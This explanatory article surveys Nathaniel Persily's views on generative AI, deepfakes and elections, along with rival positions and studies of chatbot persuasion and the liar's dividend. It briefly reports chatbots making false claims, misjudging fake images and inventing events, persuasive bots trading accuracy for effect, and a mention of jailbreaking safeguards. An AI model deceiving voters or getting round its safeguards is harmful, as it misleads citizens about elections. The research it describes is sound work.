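# Nathaniel Persily on generative AI, deepfakes and democratic elections

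## Persily's path from election law and social media to AI

Nathaniel Persily is an American legal scholar who studies election law and how digital technology affects democracy. He holds the James B. McClatchy chair at Stanford Law School. He has been less alarmed about artificial intelligence than many commentators. His essay "Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem" argued that AI amplifies what good and bad political actors already try to do, and that by 2024 panic over AI had harmed democracy more than AI-made imagery had. He has also campaigned for a law that would require large online services to share data with independent researchers. Both positions developed from work he did before today's AI systems existed.

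### From district maps to the internet

Persily earned a law degree at Stanford in 1998 and a doctorate in political science at Berkeley in 2002. His first field was what American law schools call the law of democracy, which covers voting rights, political parties, campaign finance, redistricting and how elections are run. He co-wrote *The Law of Democracy*, a casebook on the subject, with four others.

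Much of this work was practical. When a state's politicians cannot agree on a new map of electoral districts, a court may appoint an outside expert, known as a special master, to draw one. New Hampshire's supreme court appointed Persily for this reason in 2022. According to his Stanford Law School faculty page, *Nathaniel Persily*, he has also served as a special master or court-appointed expert on districting plans in Connecticut, Georgia, Maryland, New York, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. He was also senior research director of the Presidential Commission on Election Administration.

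Persily turned to technology in 2013, when he left Columbia Law School for Stanford. Many people still held what he later called "the utopian view of the internet as a liberation technology", and they associated digital campaigning with small donors and the Obama campaign's data experts. The 2016 election ended that optimism. He started Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet with the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Rob Reich, and in 2017 he published an essay, "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?". According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Profile* of him, he argued that the internet made room for populist nationalism by speeding up the decline of institutions that had stood between politicians and voters, chiefly professional media and political parties. He considered the internet a populist medium by nature and well suited to the movement, but not its main cause.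 He later reasoned about AI in much the same way, as something that strengthens existing forces.

His Stanford titles have changed since then, so older biographies can be out of date. Persily co-directed the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, which researches technology policy, from its launch in June 2019. His first co-director was the computer scientist Dan Boneh, whom the communication scholar Jeff Hancock replaced in February 2023, according to *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center* (2023). The Tech Impact and Policy Center took over the center's work in September 2025, according to the Cyber Policy Center's archive notice. Persily's current faculty page lists no post for him at either center.

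At the law school, he now co-directs the Stanford AI Governance Lab and, with his colleague Julian Nyarko, the Stanford Law AI Initiative. Stanford Law School's *AI Initiative* describes the latter as a hub for the school's AI research centers, labs and clinics. Stanford gives no starting date for either role, but it was calling him co-director of the Initiative by May 2026.

### The New Hampshire robocall and some terms

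In January 2024, on the eve of New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received calls from a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden. Biden's supporters were asking people to write his name on the ballot, but the voice told voters not to do so and to "save your vote" for the general election in November. (People who vote in a primary can still vote in November.) According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to try to keep Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted commissioning the calls. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

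The voice came from generative AI, a system that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The recording was a deepfake, which is realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video showing a person saying or doing something that did not happen. Synthetic media is a broader term for any media that AI has made or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. If the state's election office had used a computer-made voice that wasn't based on a real person to read out polling hours over the phone, the recording would have been synthetic media but not a deepfake.

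Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false. Whoever ordered the recording knew that Biden had never spoken those words, so the calls were disinformation. Misinformation is any false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. A voter who believed the call and repeated its advice to a neighbor would have spread misinformation but not disinformation.

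A platform is a large online service, such as Facebook or YouTube, that hosts and ranks what its users post. The New Hampshire calls went over the telephone network, where no platform could label them or take them down, and the legal response came from telephone law. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing restrictions on robocalls. The Brennan Center pointed out that the ruling leaves gaps. A caller may still use a cloned voice if the recipient has consented in advance, and voters can easily give that consent without realizing it. Political robocalls to landlines need no consent at all, and Americans over 65 use landlines more than younger people do.

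Robocalls that mislead voters also predate generative AI. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls falsely told people that voting would take place a day later. In New Hampshire, AI made it possible to imitate a trusted voice at almost no cost.

### *Social Media and Democracy*

Persily's main effort to establish what researchers knew about technology and politics was *Social Media and Democracy*, published by Cambridge University Press in August 2020, before generative AI was in wide use. He edited the book with Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University. The two wrote the introduction and conclusion, and the other contributors each reviewed the research on one topic. The first half covers possible harms: disinformation, polarization, hate speech, automated accounts, political advertising and upheaval in journalism. The second half covers remedies, including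 corrections of false claims, transparency rules and changes to Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

Persily and Tucker (2020), in the book's *Introduction*, described a field that had swung from one conventional wisdom to another. The little early research on the internet and politics leaned toward optimism. After the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, observers blamed bots, foreign interference, targeted advertisements and echo chambers for results that had surprised them. Some scholars stressed these dangers. Others thought that people had exaggerated them, and doubted that the technology mattered much apart from wider social causes. Persily and Tucker feared that lawmakers were acting on "folk theories" of what technology does to democracy, and might make things worse.

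Several chapters gave the editors grounds for caution. Pablo Barberá examined the belief that social media confines people to like-minded groups and found that most of the research contradicted it. Users encountered opposing views and varied news sources at least as often online as offline. The ranking algorithms that choose what users see appeared to affect polarization less than many had assumed, and fewer people than expected lived in closed-off news enclaves. Most of his evidence came from Western democracies, so the conclusion may not hold elsewhere. Barberá had taken a job at Facebook by the time the book appeared, which the editors disclosed.

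Andrew Guess and Benjamin Lyons warned against treating social media as the main reason so many people believe false things. They also showed how much any estimate of the amount of disinformation depends on the researcher's definition. Two studies may report different figures for "disinformation" because one counts only fabricated news stories while the other counts every misleading post.

In the chapter on corrections, Chloe Wittenberg and Adam Berinsky found that a disclaimer or rebuttal seldom erases a false belief, and may even strengthen it for some people. Corrections worked best when they came from a source people already trusted and did not attack their wider outlook. This suggests that a warning label may not undo the effect of a convincing fake.

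The law had not kept up with online political advertising. Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout described a gap in American regulation of online advertisements, especially "issue ads", which discuss a controversial subject without backing or opposing a candidate. The editors remarked that, given this gap, Russia's purchase of online advertisements in 2016 should have surprised nobody. Google, Facebook and Twitter later opened public archives of political advertisements that went beyond what the law required, though Fowler, Franz and Ridout still wanted more detail.

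Persily and Tucker therefore argued that a government bears a burden of proof when it wants to reduce the spread of false news. It needs to know who shares the stories and whether those people believe them or just like the stories' politics, because a remedy for the first group will not work on the second. It also needs to know how exposure to the stories affects people, or it can't tell what reducing exposure would gain. The gain has to be large, because the usual remedy gives Facebook and Google the power to decide what is true. Persily and Tucker thought that research had only begun to supply those answers in 2020.

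### Why the answers were missing

The editors' closing chapter, "The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research", attributed the ignorance largely to who held the data. Political scientists used to work with public records, such as election returns and the census, or with surveys they ran themselves. But a few companies own the records of what people read and share online, and they have little to gain from letting outsiders see them.

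This had already skewed the research. Most of the studies the book reviewed used Twitter data, which was comparatively easy to get, although nobody believed Twitter was the platform that mattered most in politics. The influential studies of Facebook came mainly from its own employees or from academics with special arrangements that often let the company approve a paper before publication. Readers of a favorable study could not know how many unfavorable ones the company had withheld.

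Outsiders relying on what they could see ran into another problem. A search of a large platform will turn up examples of almost anything, sometimes millions of them. Such counts mean little without data on how much of what people saw was false or hateful and how many people saw it, and only the companies had that data.

Privacy concerns, which the editors took seriously, also made it harder for researchers to get data from the platforms. In 2014 a Cambridge University researcher, acting in a private capacity, put a psychological questionnaire on Facebook and collected data on the people who answered it and on their friends, who had not consented. He passed data on at least 50 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's campaign. After the scandal broke, the platforms cut back access for researchers in general. Europe's data protection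 law, the GDPR, has an exception for research, but Persily and Tucker reported that the platforms' lawyers read it narrowly.

The missing data weaken the book's reassuring findings as well as its alarming ones. Without measuring what Facebook's users saw, researchers could neither show nor rule out that false stories had swung an election. Persily was by then co-chairing Social Science One, a project to open Facebook data to academics, and he later drafted a bill that would require such access.

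### The 2026 task force volume

In the fall of 2025, the American Political Science Association (APSA) set up a Presidential Task Force on AI, Politics, and Political Science, co-chaired by Persily, Tucker and Taeku Lee (APSA, 2026). Persily and Tucker again edited the resulting report, a book that Stanford presented as the successor to the 2020 volume.

The editors released the draft chapters as preprints in the spring of 2026, and Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) announced the full draft on May 6. Persily explained that they wanted the chapters out well before publication because the subject was "evolving so rapidly." Stanford at one point gave October 2026 as the book's publication date, but Cambridge University Press now lists it for January 2027.

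*Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026) has twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars. *Social Media and Democracy* (2020) was limited to online communication and its regulation, while the new volume also covers national security, the labor market, public administration, race and gender, and political theory. One chapter deals with campaigns and elections. Others concern political science itself, including how far its researchers and students should rely on AI. Persily is an editor of the new volume, and its chapters' conclusions, like those in the 2020 book, should not be taken as his personal views. His own view is close, however, to one argument that runs through the volume, that AI's effect on politics depends on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as on what the technology can do.

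The volume's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2026), identifies four recurring problems. One is the power of a few AI corporations, which the chapter calls unprecedented. This problem dates from the social media years but has grown. In 2020 the complaint was that a few firms held the data, and now a few firms also build the systems that voters consult, campaigns write with and scholars use for research.

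Another recurring problem is that the outputs of AI models are opaque and hard to replicate. A researcher might ask a chatbot a thousand questions about the candidates in an election and record the answers, but the same question, asked twice, can bring different replies. If the company changes the model a month later, a second team cannot repeat the study, and neither team can see inside the system to find out why it answered as it did. Political scientists had trouble getting Facebook's records, but those records at least existed and stayed the same.

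The remaining two are bias in AI systems and the lack of agreed benchmarks, or standard tests, for evaluating them. They make each other worse. One group of researchers may report that a model leans left and another that it is even-handed, and without a common test, researchers have no good way to settle which group is right.

An epilogue lists questions the discipline will have to answer about agentic AI, tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The editors, Persily and Tucker (2026), acknowledged that such a book dates quickly. In their abstract, they called any attempt to take stock of AI and politics in the summer of 2026 "necessarily fraught" and offered the volume as a snapshot. The drafts appeared six months before the November 2026 midterms, the first American national elections since 2024.

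## Persily's argument about AI and elections

In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, Persily (2024) argued that panic over AI had become a bigger problem for democracy than the fakes people feared. The essay appeared on September 24, 2024, six weeks before the presidential election, in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and American democracy that he edited with economist Erik Brynjolfsson, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two others. A UCLA law journal reprinted the essay in 2025, and Stanford reposted its opening in March 2026, but its judgments date from before the vote.

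Persily made much the same case in talks. He gave many of his reasons briefly in the slides for *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, which appear to date from January 2024. The slides are more tentative than the essay. His answer to how AI might affect elections began "We don't really know, but probably".

### Old goals at lower cost

The essay starts from the maxim that AI makes all actors, good and bad, better able to achieve "the same goals they have always had." Governments wanted to disrupt rivals' elections and candidates wanted to win their own before AI existed, and AI changes the means they have to do so.

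Persily gave one example of each kind. Foreign intelligence officials trying to interfere in an election used to depend on their staff's language skills. Generative AI lets them produce targeted disinformation in the voters' own language at much lower cost. His other example is a challenger with little money, who can't pay for advertisements, professional campaign materials or a jingle, and has no volunteers to talk to voters online or by phone. AI can produce all of these materials and talk to voters in place of volunteers. Persily's slides included a demonstration of Ashley, an AI telephone canvasser made by Civox.

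The slides extend the point to fundraising, to getting supporters to vote (or discouraging opponents from voting), and to the work of election offices. Officials could use AI to choose and manage polling places, allocate resources for mail ballots, look for fraud and check voters' signatures. Election offices rejected about 1.2 million mail ballots in 2024, mainly because a signature was missing or did not match, according to *Election Administration, 2024 to 2026* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law of a talk Persily gave in 2025. Signature-matching software could reduce or increase the number of valid ballots rejected, depending on whether it is more accurate than current checks.

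Researchers can check Persily's claim about falling costs against what campaigns and foreign operations spend and produce. His prediction that AI will allow poor challengers to compete with well-funded incumbents is less certain, because incumbents can buy the same tools. The maxim is closer to a judgment about where to look for AI's effects. Almost any use of AI in a campaign fits it, so it can't be used to predict which side will gain more. It also barely covers harm that nobody intends, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong polling place, although Persily did worry about that case.

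### How AI's problems differ from those of social media

Persily has studied both social media and generative AI, and he warned against treating AI as a repeat of social media. In his slides he compared them problem by problem. With disinformation, social media distributed and amplified false stories, while AI generates them. A fake that nobody passes on does little damage, so the harm an AI-made fake can do depends heavily on how platforms handle it.

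Persily described platforms as doing less content moderation, meaning the rules and decisions on what to remove, label or show less often. Twitter's change into X had disrupted established moderation practices, widened the range of policies that other companies thought they could get away with, and reduced their cooperation against new threats. Companies had cut the teams that worked on safety and elections. Investigations, lawsuits and their own past mistakes, such as their handling of the story about Hunter Biden's laptop, had made them wary of intervening. But they had also moved news feeds away from politics, which would tend to limit the audience for political fakes.

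Persily thought AI changed persuasion only in degree. Social media already let campaigns aim advertisements at narrow groups, and AI does this more precisely and for less money. He saw a bigger change in surveillance. The old complaint was that platforms mined their users' data, but AI lets its users, including governments, mine data about whole populations.

Concerns about bias also differ. Critics of social media objected to hate speech and slanted news feeds, while the concerns about AI are slant in what a model writes and "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. Finally, a few companies now build the leading language models, much as a few platforms controlled much of the market for information and advertising. Persily noted an exception for open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

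This comparison is mostly descriptive, and it broadens Persily's position beyond the claim that deepfakes don't matter much. In the same slides, he asked whether people had become obsessed with deepfakes when "AI" could also mean the ranking algorithms that platforms had used for years, and "democracy" could also mean election administration and cybersecurity.

### Two reasons to fear synthetic media

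People could lie with edited photographs and human impersonators long before generative AI, so Persily asked what synthetic media adds. In an undated summary posted by Stanford Law School, he gave two possible reasons to fear it more than older forms of deception. One is that people expect it to be "uniquely persuasive", and the other is that it can reach a scale, or a certain audience, that other media cannot.

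His slides weighed the danger separately for each medium:

| Medium | Reason for concern | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | AI could flood public debate with it | Production costs were not the main obstacle, and existing countermeasures may work |
| Images | Fakes may be impossible to detect | Photoshop was already good, but fakes made with it were not everywhere in US campaigns |
| Audio | Fake robocalls and recordings | Existing laws may cover them |
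| Video | Persuasive deepfakes | Mainstream media may act as a check |

Persily put question marks after the reasons for caution about audio and video. The New Hampshire robocall soon tested the reason about audio, and existing telephone law did cover cloned voices, though with gaps.

The row on text weakens the essay's opening example of a foreign intelligence agency. If the cost of writing propaganda was never the main obstacle, making it cheaper helps the agency less than the essay suggests. An agency that lacked fluent writers would still benefit, but it would have to get people to read its posts.

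Researchers have learned more about AI persuasion since Persily asked whether synthetic media is unusually persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), a chapter by Flanigan, Foos and colleagues in the volume Persily co-edited with Tucker, concludes that AI can persuade better than traditional campaign methods. This conclusion covers campaigning in general, including honest campaigning, so it supports Persily's first reason for fear but doesn't show that deepfakes in particular change votes.

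### The claim about panic

By September 2024, Persily noted, surveys had found that most Americans thought AI-generated disinformation would determine the outcome of the presidential election. He acknowledged that there were thousands of deepfakes about the race, as well as others in national elections abroad, but wrote that the panic had "proven to be more of a democracy problem" than the imagery.

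The press had given people reason to panic. The Atlantic Council (2024) quoted a *Washington Post* headline from that April: "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them". Fakes circulating at the time included images of Donald Trump under arrest and of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former health official whom many on the right disliked for his role in the pandemic response.

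At a Harvard panel in May 2024, Persily said that deepfakes were rare but that the media could greatly expand their reach, according to the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). In his slides, under the heading "Overreaction as the Greater Danger", he warned against drawing attention to fakes that would otherwise do no harm. Suppose that 300 people see a crude fake of a senator. A television report that shows the clip to warn about it may reach a million people, all of whom learn that such fakes exist. Some will then doubt the next genuine recording they see. Persily considered this loss of trust in all media a greater risk than the effect of any single lie.

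Researchers can test several steps in Persily's argument by counting deepfakes, measuring how many people see them only through news reports, and checking whether warnings make people distrust real footage. His conclusion that panic did more harm than deepfakes is a judgment, because there is no common scale for comparing a voter deceived by a fake with a voter who stops believing the news. The effects of deepfakes and panic are also hard to separate. A convincing fake can damage trust even if journalists report on it calmly, so some of the harm he blamed on panic may come from the deepfakes themselves.

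Still, the survey result supports him in one respect. People who expect AI disinformation to decide an election already have a reason to reject the outcome if their candidate loses, even if no deepfake changed a vote.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives dishonest people. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit.

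The tactic requires no deepfake, only an excuse that the public finds plausible, and the excuse is often hard to disprove. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reported that experts had in many cases failed to settle whether a recording was authentic, and that detection software was unreliable. The same researchers went on to test the liar's dividend in experiments.

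The concept strengthens the claim about panic. Alarming reports about undetectable fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence, so they can help liars even in a race with no deepfakes. Accurate warnings can have the same effect, which makes the problem difficult for journalists and election officials.

At the Ash Center panel, Persily connected AI panic with the erosion of trust in authentic content. In a discussion at the end of 2024, he pointed out that several politicians had dismissed true but unflattering events as "AI-generated", according to the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024). Such denials fit the idea of the liar's dividend, although neither event's summary records him using that term or claiming that panic caused them.

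### Larger forces

In his slides, Persily ranks technology below "the larger sociopolitical forces at work". Extreme polarization and distrust of institutions were already deeply rooted, and he thought technology might make them worse or slightly better. He also wrote that people will believe lies as long as the leaders they follow keep spreading them. If a party's supporters already believe their leader's claim that an election was stolen, a fake video of ballot-stuffing adds little to that belief.

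He repeated the ranking at the May 2024 panel, where he cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. He said AI would affect democracy but would matter less than the sociological causes of democracy's troubles. This extends his 2017 argument about the internet and populism. The ranking is partly an empirical claim about what causes distrust and partly a judgment about what deserves attention. It is hard to test because AI may work through the same polarization that he ranked above it. He acknowledges some of this difficulty in his slides, where he calls AI's independent impact "unclear".

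### His view since the 2024 election

Persily's view of deepfakes has stayed the same in his public statements up to May 2026. At the end of 2024 he observed that the most widespread AI-generated images were largely satirical and built on stories already in circulation. The Ash Center reported that the political theorist Danielle Allen and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who spoke alongside him, agreed that most of the early fears had not come true. All three still thought AI was entering every part of elections. On the Stanford podcast The Future of Everything, Persily also discussed the limited impact of deepfakes.

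In December 2025, at a seminar about the coming midterms, Persily again described the deepfakes of 2024 as largely satirical and saw little evidence that they had confused voters. The risks that CDDRL reported him raising for 2026 were administrative and political, and AI was not among them. They included challenges to the ballots of soldiers and other citizens overseas, efforts to purge voter rolls, high turnover among election officials, and fear that federal troops or immigration agents might appear at polling places. He also cited the more than 227 bomb threats made against polling places and election offices. No one found any explosives, but he worried that such threats would keep voters at home. He discussed the possibility that Congress would refuse to seat members who had won their elections.

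The range of AI questions Persily works on has grown. When Stanford Law School announced the task force volume in May 2026, he said he hoped it would start "a society-wide conversation on the political implications of AI." He and Tucker expressed "anxiety and excitement", and cautioned that it was early to judge. They go well beyond deepfakes to consider AI agents and the power of AI companies, but they don't retract what Persily wrote in 2024 about panic. All these statements came before the November 2026 midterms.

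### What he recommends

Persily's recommendations are modest, and in his slides he asked whether they would make a difference. He wanted more disclosure about who uses AI tools in politics and how, including through open-source tools and APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. A rule that covered only a company's own chatbot would not apply to a campaign that used the same model through another firm's product or ran an open model on its own computers.

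He also favored encouraging companies to label AI-generated content and to watermark it by embedding a signal in the file that identifies it as AI-made. Both measures are technically difficult, and he was not certain that they could work quickly enough to matter. He also called for audits of AI systems for accuracy and for political and racial bias.

Persily's most specific proposal was to curb the use of chatbots for critical election information, such as the location of a polling place. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting even if nobody meant to mislead them. The Ash Center noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2024 by redirecting political queries to authoritative sources such as the Associated Press and the voting information site CanIVote.org.

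In December 2025, Persily advised states to spend more on counting mail ballots quickly. Slow counts, of which California's is the slowest, give people time to spread false stories, whether written by a person or an AI system, about ballots that officials "found" late. He also urged courts to resolve challenges to President Trump's executive order on proof of citizenship before the 2026 election cycle began, and urged the House to settle well before the vote its rules on objections to seating members, CDDRL reported. He mainly wants platforms to share data with independent researchers, a demand that predates his work on AI.

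Persily wrote in the slides that banning the use of AI tools for politics is "a fool's errand." His objection to a general ban does not show what he thinks of narrower laws against deceptive deepfakes. Neither the essay's abstract nor the slides take a position on whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech allows such laws.

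## Rival views and the evidence from elections

Writers who disagree with Persily about what to do next often agree with him that deepfakes mattered less in 2024 than many people had feared. They dispute whether that year was a fair sample of what AI can do to an election, and whether deepfakes were ever the right thing to worry about.

### Three other positions

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wants stronger safeguards and new laws. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether people overhyped AI before the 2024 election. They accept that the worst cases did not happen, but they expect the experiments with AI that foreign governments, campaigns and activists ran in 2024 to become routine. They want lawmakers to require disclosure of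 deepfakes in political communications, make AI developers liable for foreseeable harm to voters, and consider banning a few especially harmful kinds of fake. Persily shares their interest in disclosure and audits, but he worries more about the harm that overreaction can do.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) are more skeptical than Persily about AI's effect on elections. They argue that commentators have overestimated it because mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the tool. Voters are hard to reach in a crowded media environment, and party loyalty, identity and social position shape their choices more than any message does. They say the alarm over AI is the latest in a cycle of technology panics and distracts from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. Persily makes much the same argument about larger forces, but he thinks AI makes political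 actors more capable, while Simon and Altay doubt that the added capability wins many votes.

Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay, that the larger dangers are long-term. They predict that using AI in place of political communication may erode representation, for example if citizens have AI write to legislators who have AI read the letters. They also fear that wealth and power will concentrate until only the façade of democracy is left, and that economic trends in media and technology will further weaken trustworthy sources of information. No single election can test these predictions. Persily also worries about the power of a few AI companies and thinks the public has focused too narrowly on deepfakes, but he is less sure than they are that technology will cause damage on its own.

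### Is AI unusually persuasive?

According to Persily, one reason people might fear synthetic media is that it could be unusually persuasive. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large studies of how well chatbots persuade.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and asked about voting intentions before and after a short conversation. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

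| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Gain in stated votes for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These gaps are larger than the effect of one chatbot alone because the rival's chatbot moved people the other way. From before to after the conversation, the Harris chatbot raised her stated vote by 2.1 points and the Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. The American chatbots also made their candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote.

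Using a broader measure of candidate preference, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements. About a third of the shift remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Opinions on less familiar subjects moved further. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that in a fourth experiment, skeptics' support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics rose by nearly 15 points.

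In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

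The chatbots persuaded people mostly by supplying information. Those told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the kind of precise targeting that Persily and many others expected from AI, added only less than half a point on average.

The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In a separate test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims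 but was no more persuasive.

A finding by Hackenburg and colleagues fits Persily's maxim that AI helps all actors, good and bad. They trained a small open model further to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, and it became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money, or a foreign agency, could do the same and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

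Neither study measured the effect of a deepfake. Conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average, and participants could ask questions and raise objections, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may watch a fake video for only three seconds. A deepfake also persuades with false evidence that an event took place, while the chatbots used mostly accurate arguments. In the *Nature* study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign, as Nature Asia (2025) cautioned. Both studies also relied on what participants said, without checking how they voted.

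Other research suggests that effects will be smaller outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personalized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found stronger evidence that conversation helps, but a campaign still has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) reports that some campaigns are trying, and warns that a chatbot may make promises the campaign does not endorse.

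The task force chapter on campaigns and elections, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, sorts political work into tasks that AI can take over, assist with or leave unchanged. Its contributors conclude that AI is better at persuasion than traditional methods and speeds up the production of campaign material. Election offices have adopted it less, and mainly for back-office work, because models sometimes invent facts. The contributors see a risk that AI will concentrate control among platforms and well-funded groups, whereas Persily hopes it will help challengers with little money.

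The experiments weaken Persily's view that AI changes persuasion only in degree. No campaign could previously afford a nine-minute, fact-filled conversation with every voter who wanted one. His view that deepfakes change few votes remains untested.

### Does scale matter?

Persily's other reason for concern was that synthetic media might reach a scale or an audience that other media cannot. The evidence from the months before the 2026 midterms is more about what people made with AI than about how many voters saw it.

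The clearest case is a foreign operation described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some editors published them. The operation resembles Persily's example of an intelligence agency that no longer needs fluent writers, though the operatives still needed readers and found them by deceiving legitimate outlets.

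Counts of false claims provide less evidence about AI. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by October 26, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard did not say that AI had produced all of them. The count also does not show how many people saw each claim, which usually only the platforms know.

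None of this shows that AI-made material changed a vote. Earlier research on ordinary advertising suggests that any effect would be small. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which researchers removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. AI makes ads cheaper to produce but does not remove this limit on their influence.

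The Iranian operation and the campaign chatbots support Persily's claim that AI gives political actors new ways to pursue old goals. His belief that AI-made fakes have little effect on voters and his prediction that cheap AI will help challengers are still untested.

### Does fear of fakes damage trust?

Persily thought that panic over deepfakes would lead people to doubt genuine recordings, and that this doubt was a greater danger than the fakes. Politicians may benefit from it by dismissing real recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

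Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested that advantage in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using reports of real scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. In some responses the politician suggested that nobody could know what was true, and in others he urged supporters to rally against his opponents. Both ways of calling a true story fake raised support for the politician, and both worked better than apologizing or staying silent.

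These denials worked when people read about the scandal but largely failed when people saw it on video. They also did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result is some comfort, since most people think of video when they worry about deepfakes. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and viewers who have seen what those tools can do may accept the excuse more readily.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow came closer to Persily's claim about panic in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In two online experiments, they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones.

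Fakes can also damage trust when viewers have had no warning about them. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

People who doubt an image can now ask a chatbot about it. The Brennan Center tested how well that works between February and August 2026. It first gave six chatbots well-known falsehoods about elections, including claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six rejected them, even under pressure. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the study, said he had expected chatbots to agree with suspicious users (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation,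 which could give a suspicious reader a reason to ignore the correction.

The chatbots did much worse with images, and Norden called them "uniformly bad" at spotting fakes. Every AI tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots judged these fakes authentic, even ones they had made themselves. Some made up an event and claimed the picture showed it.

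Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large developers to embed digital labels in the images their systems make. Two months later, most chatbots did not check for those labels, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. Norden identified Google's Gemini as the only chatbot that had started to read them, and its performance improved. But a company can embed a label that only its own software can read, so one firm's chatbot may miss another firm's label.

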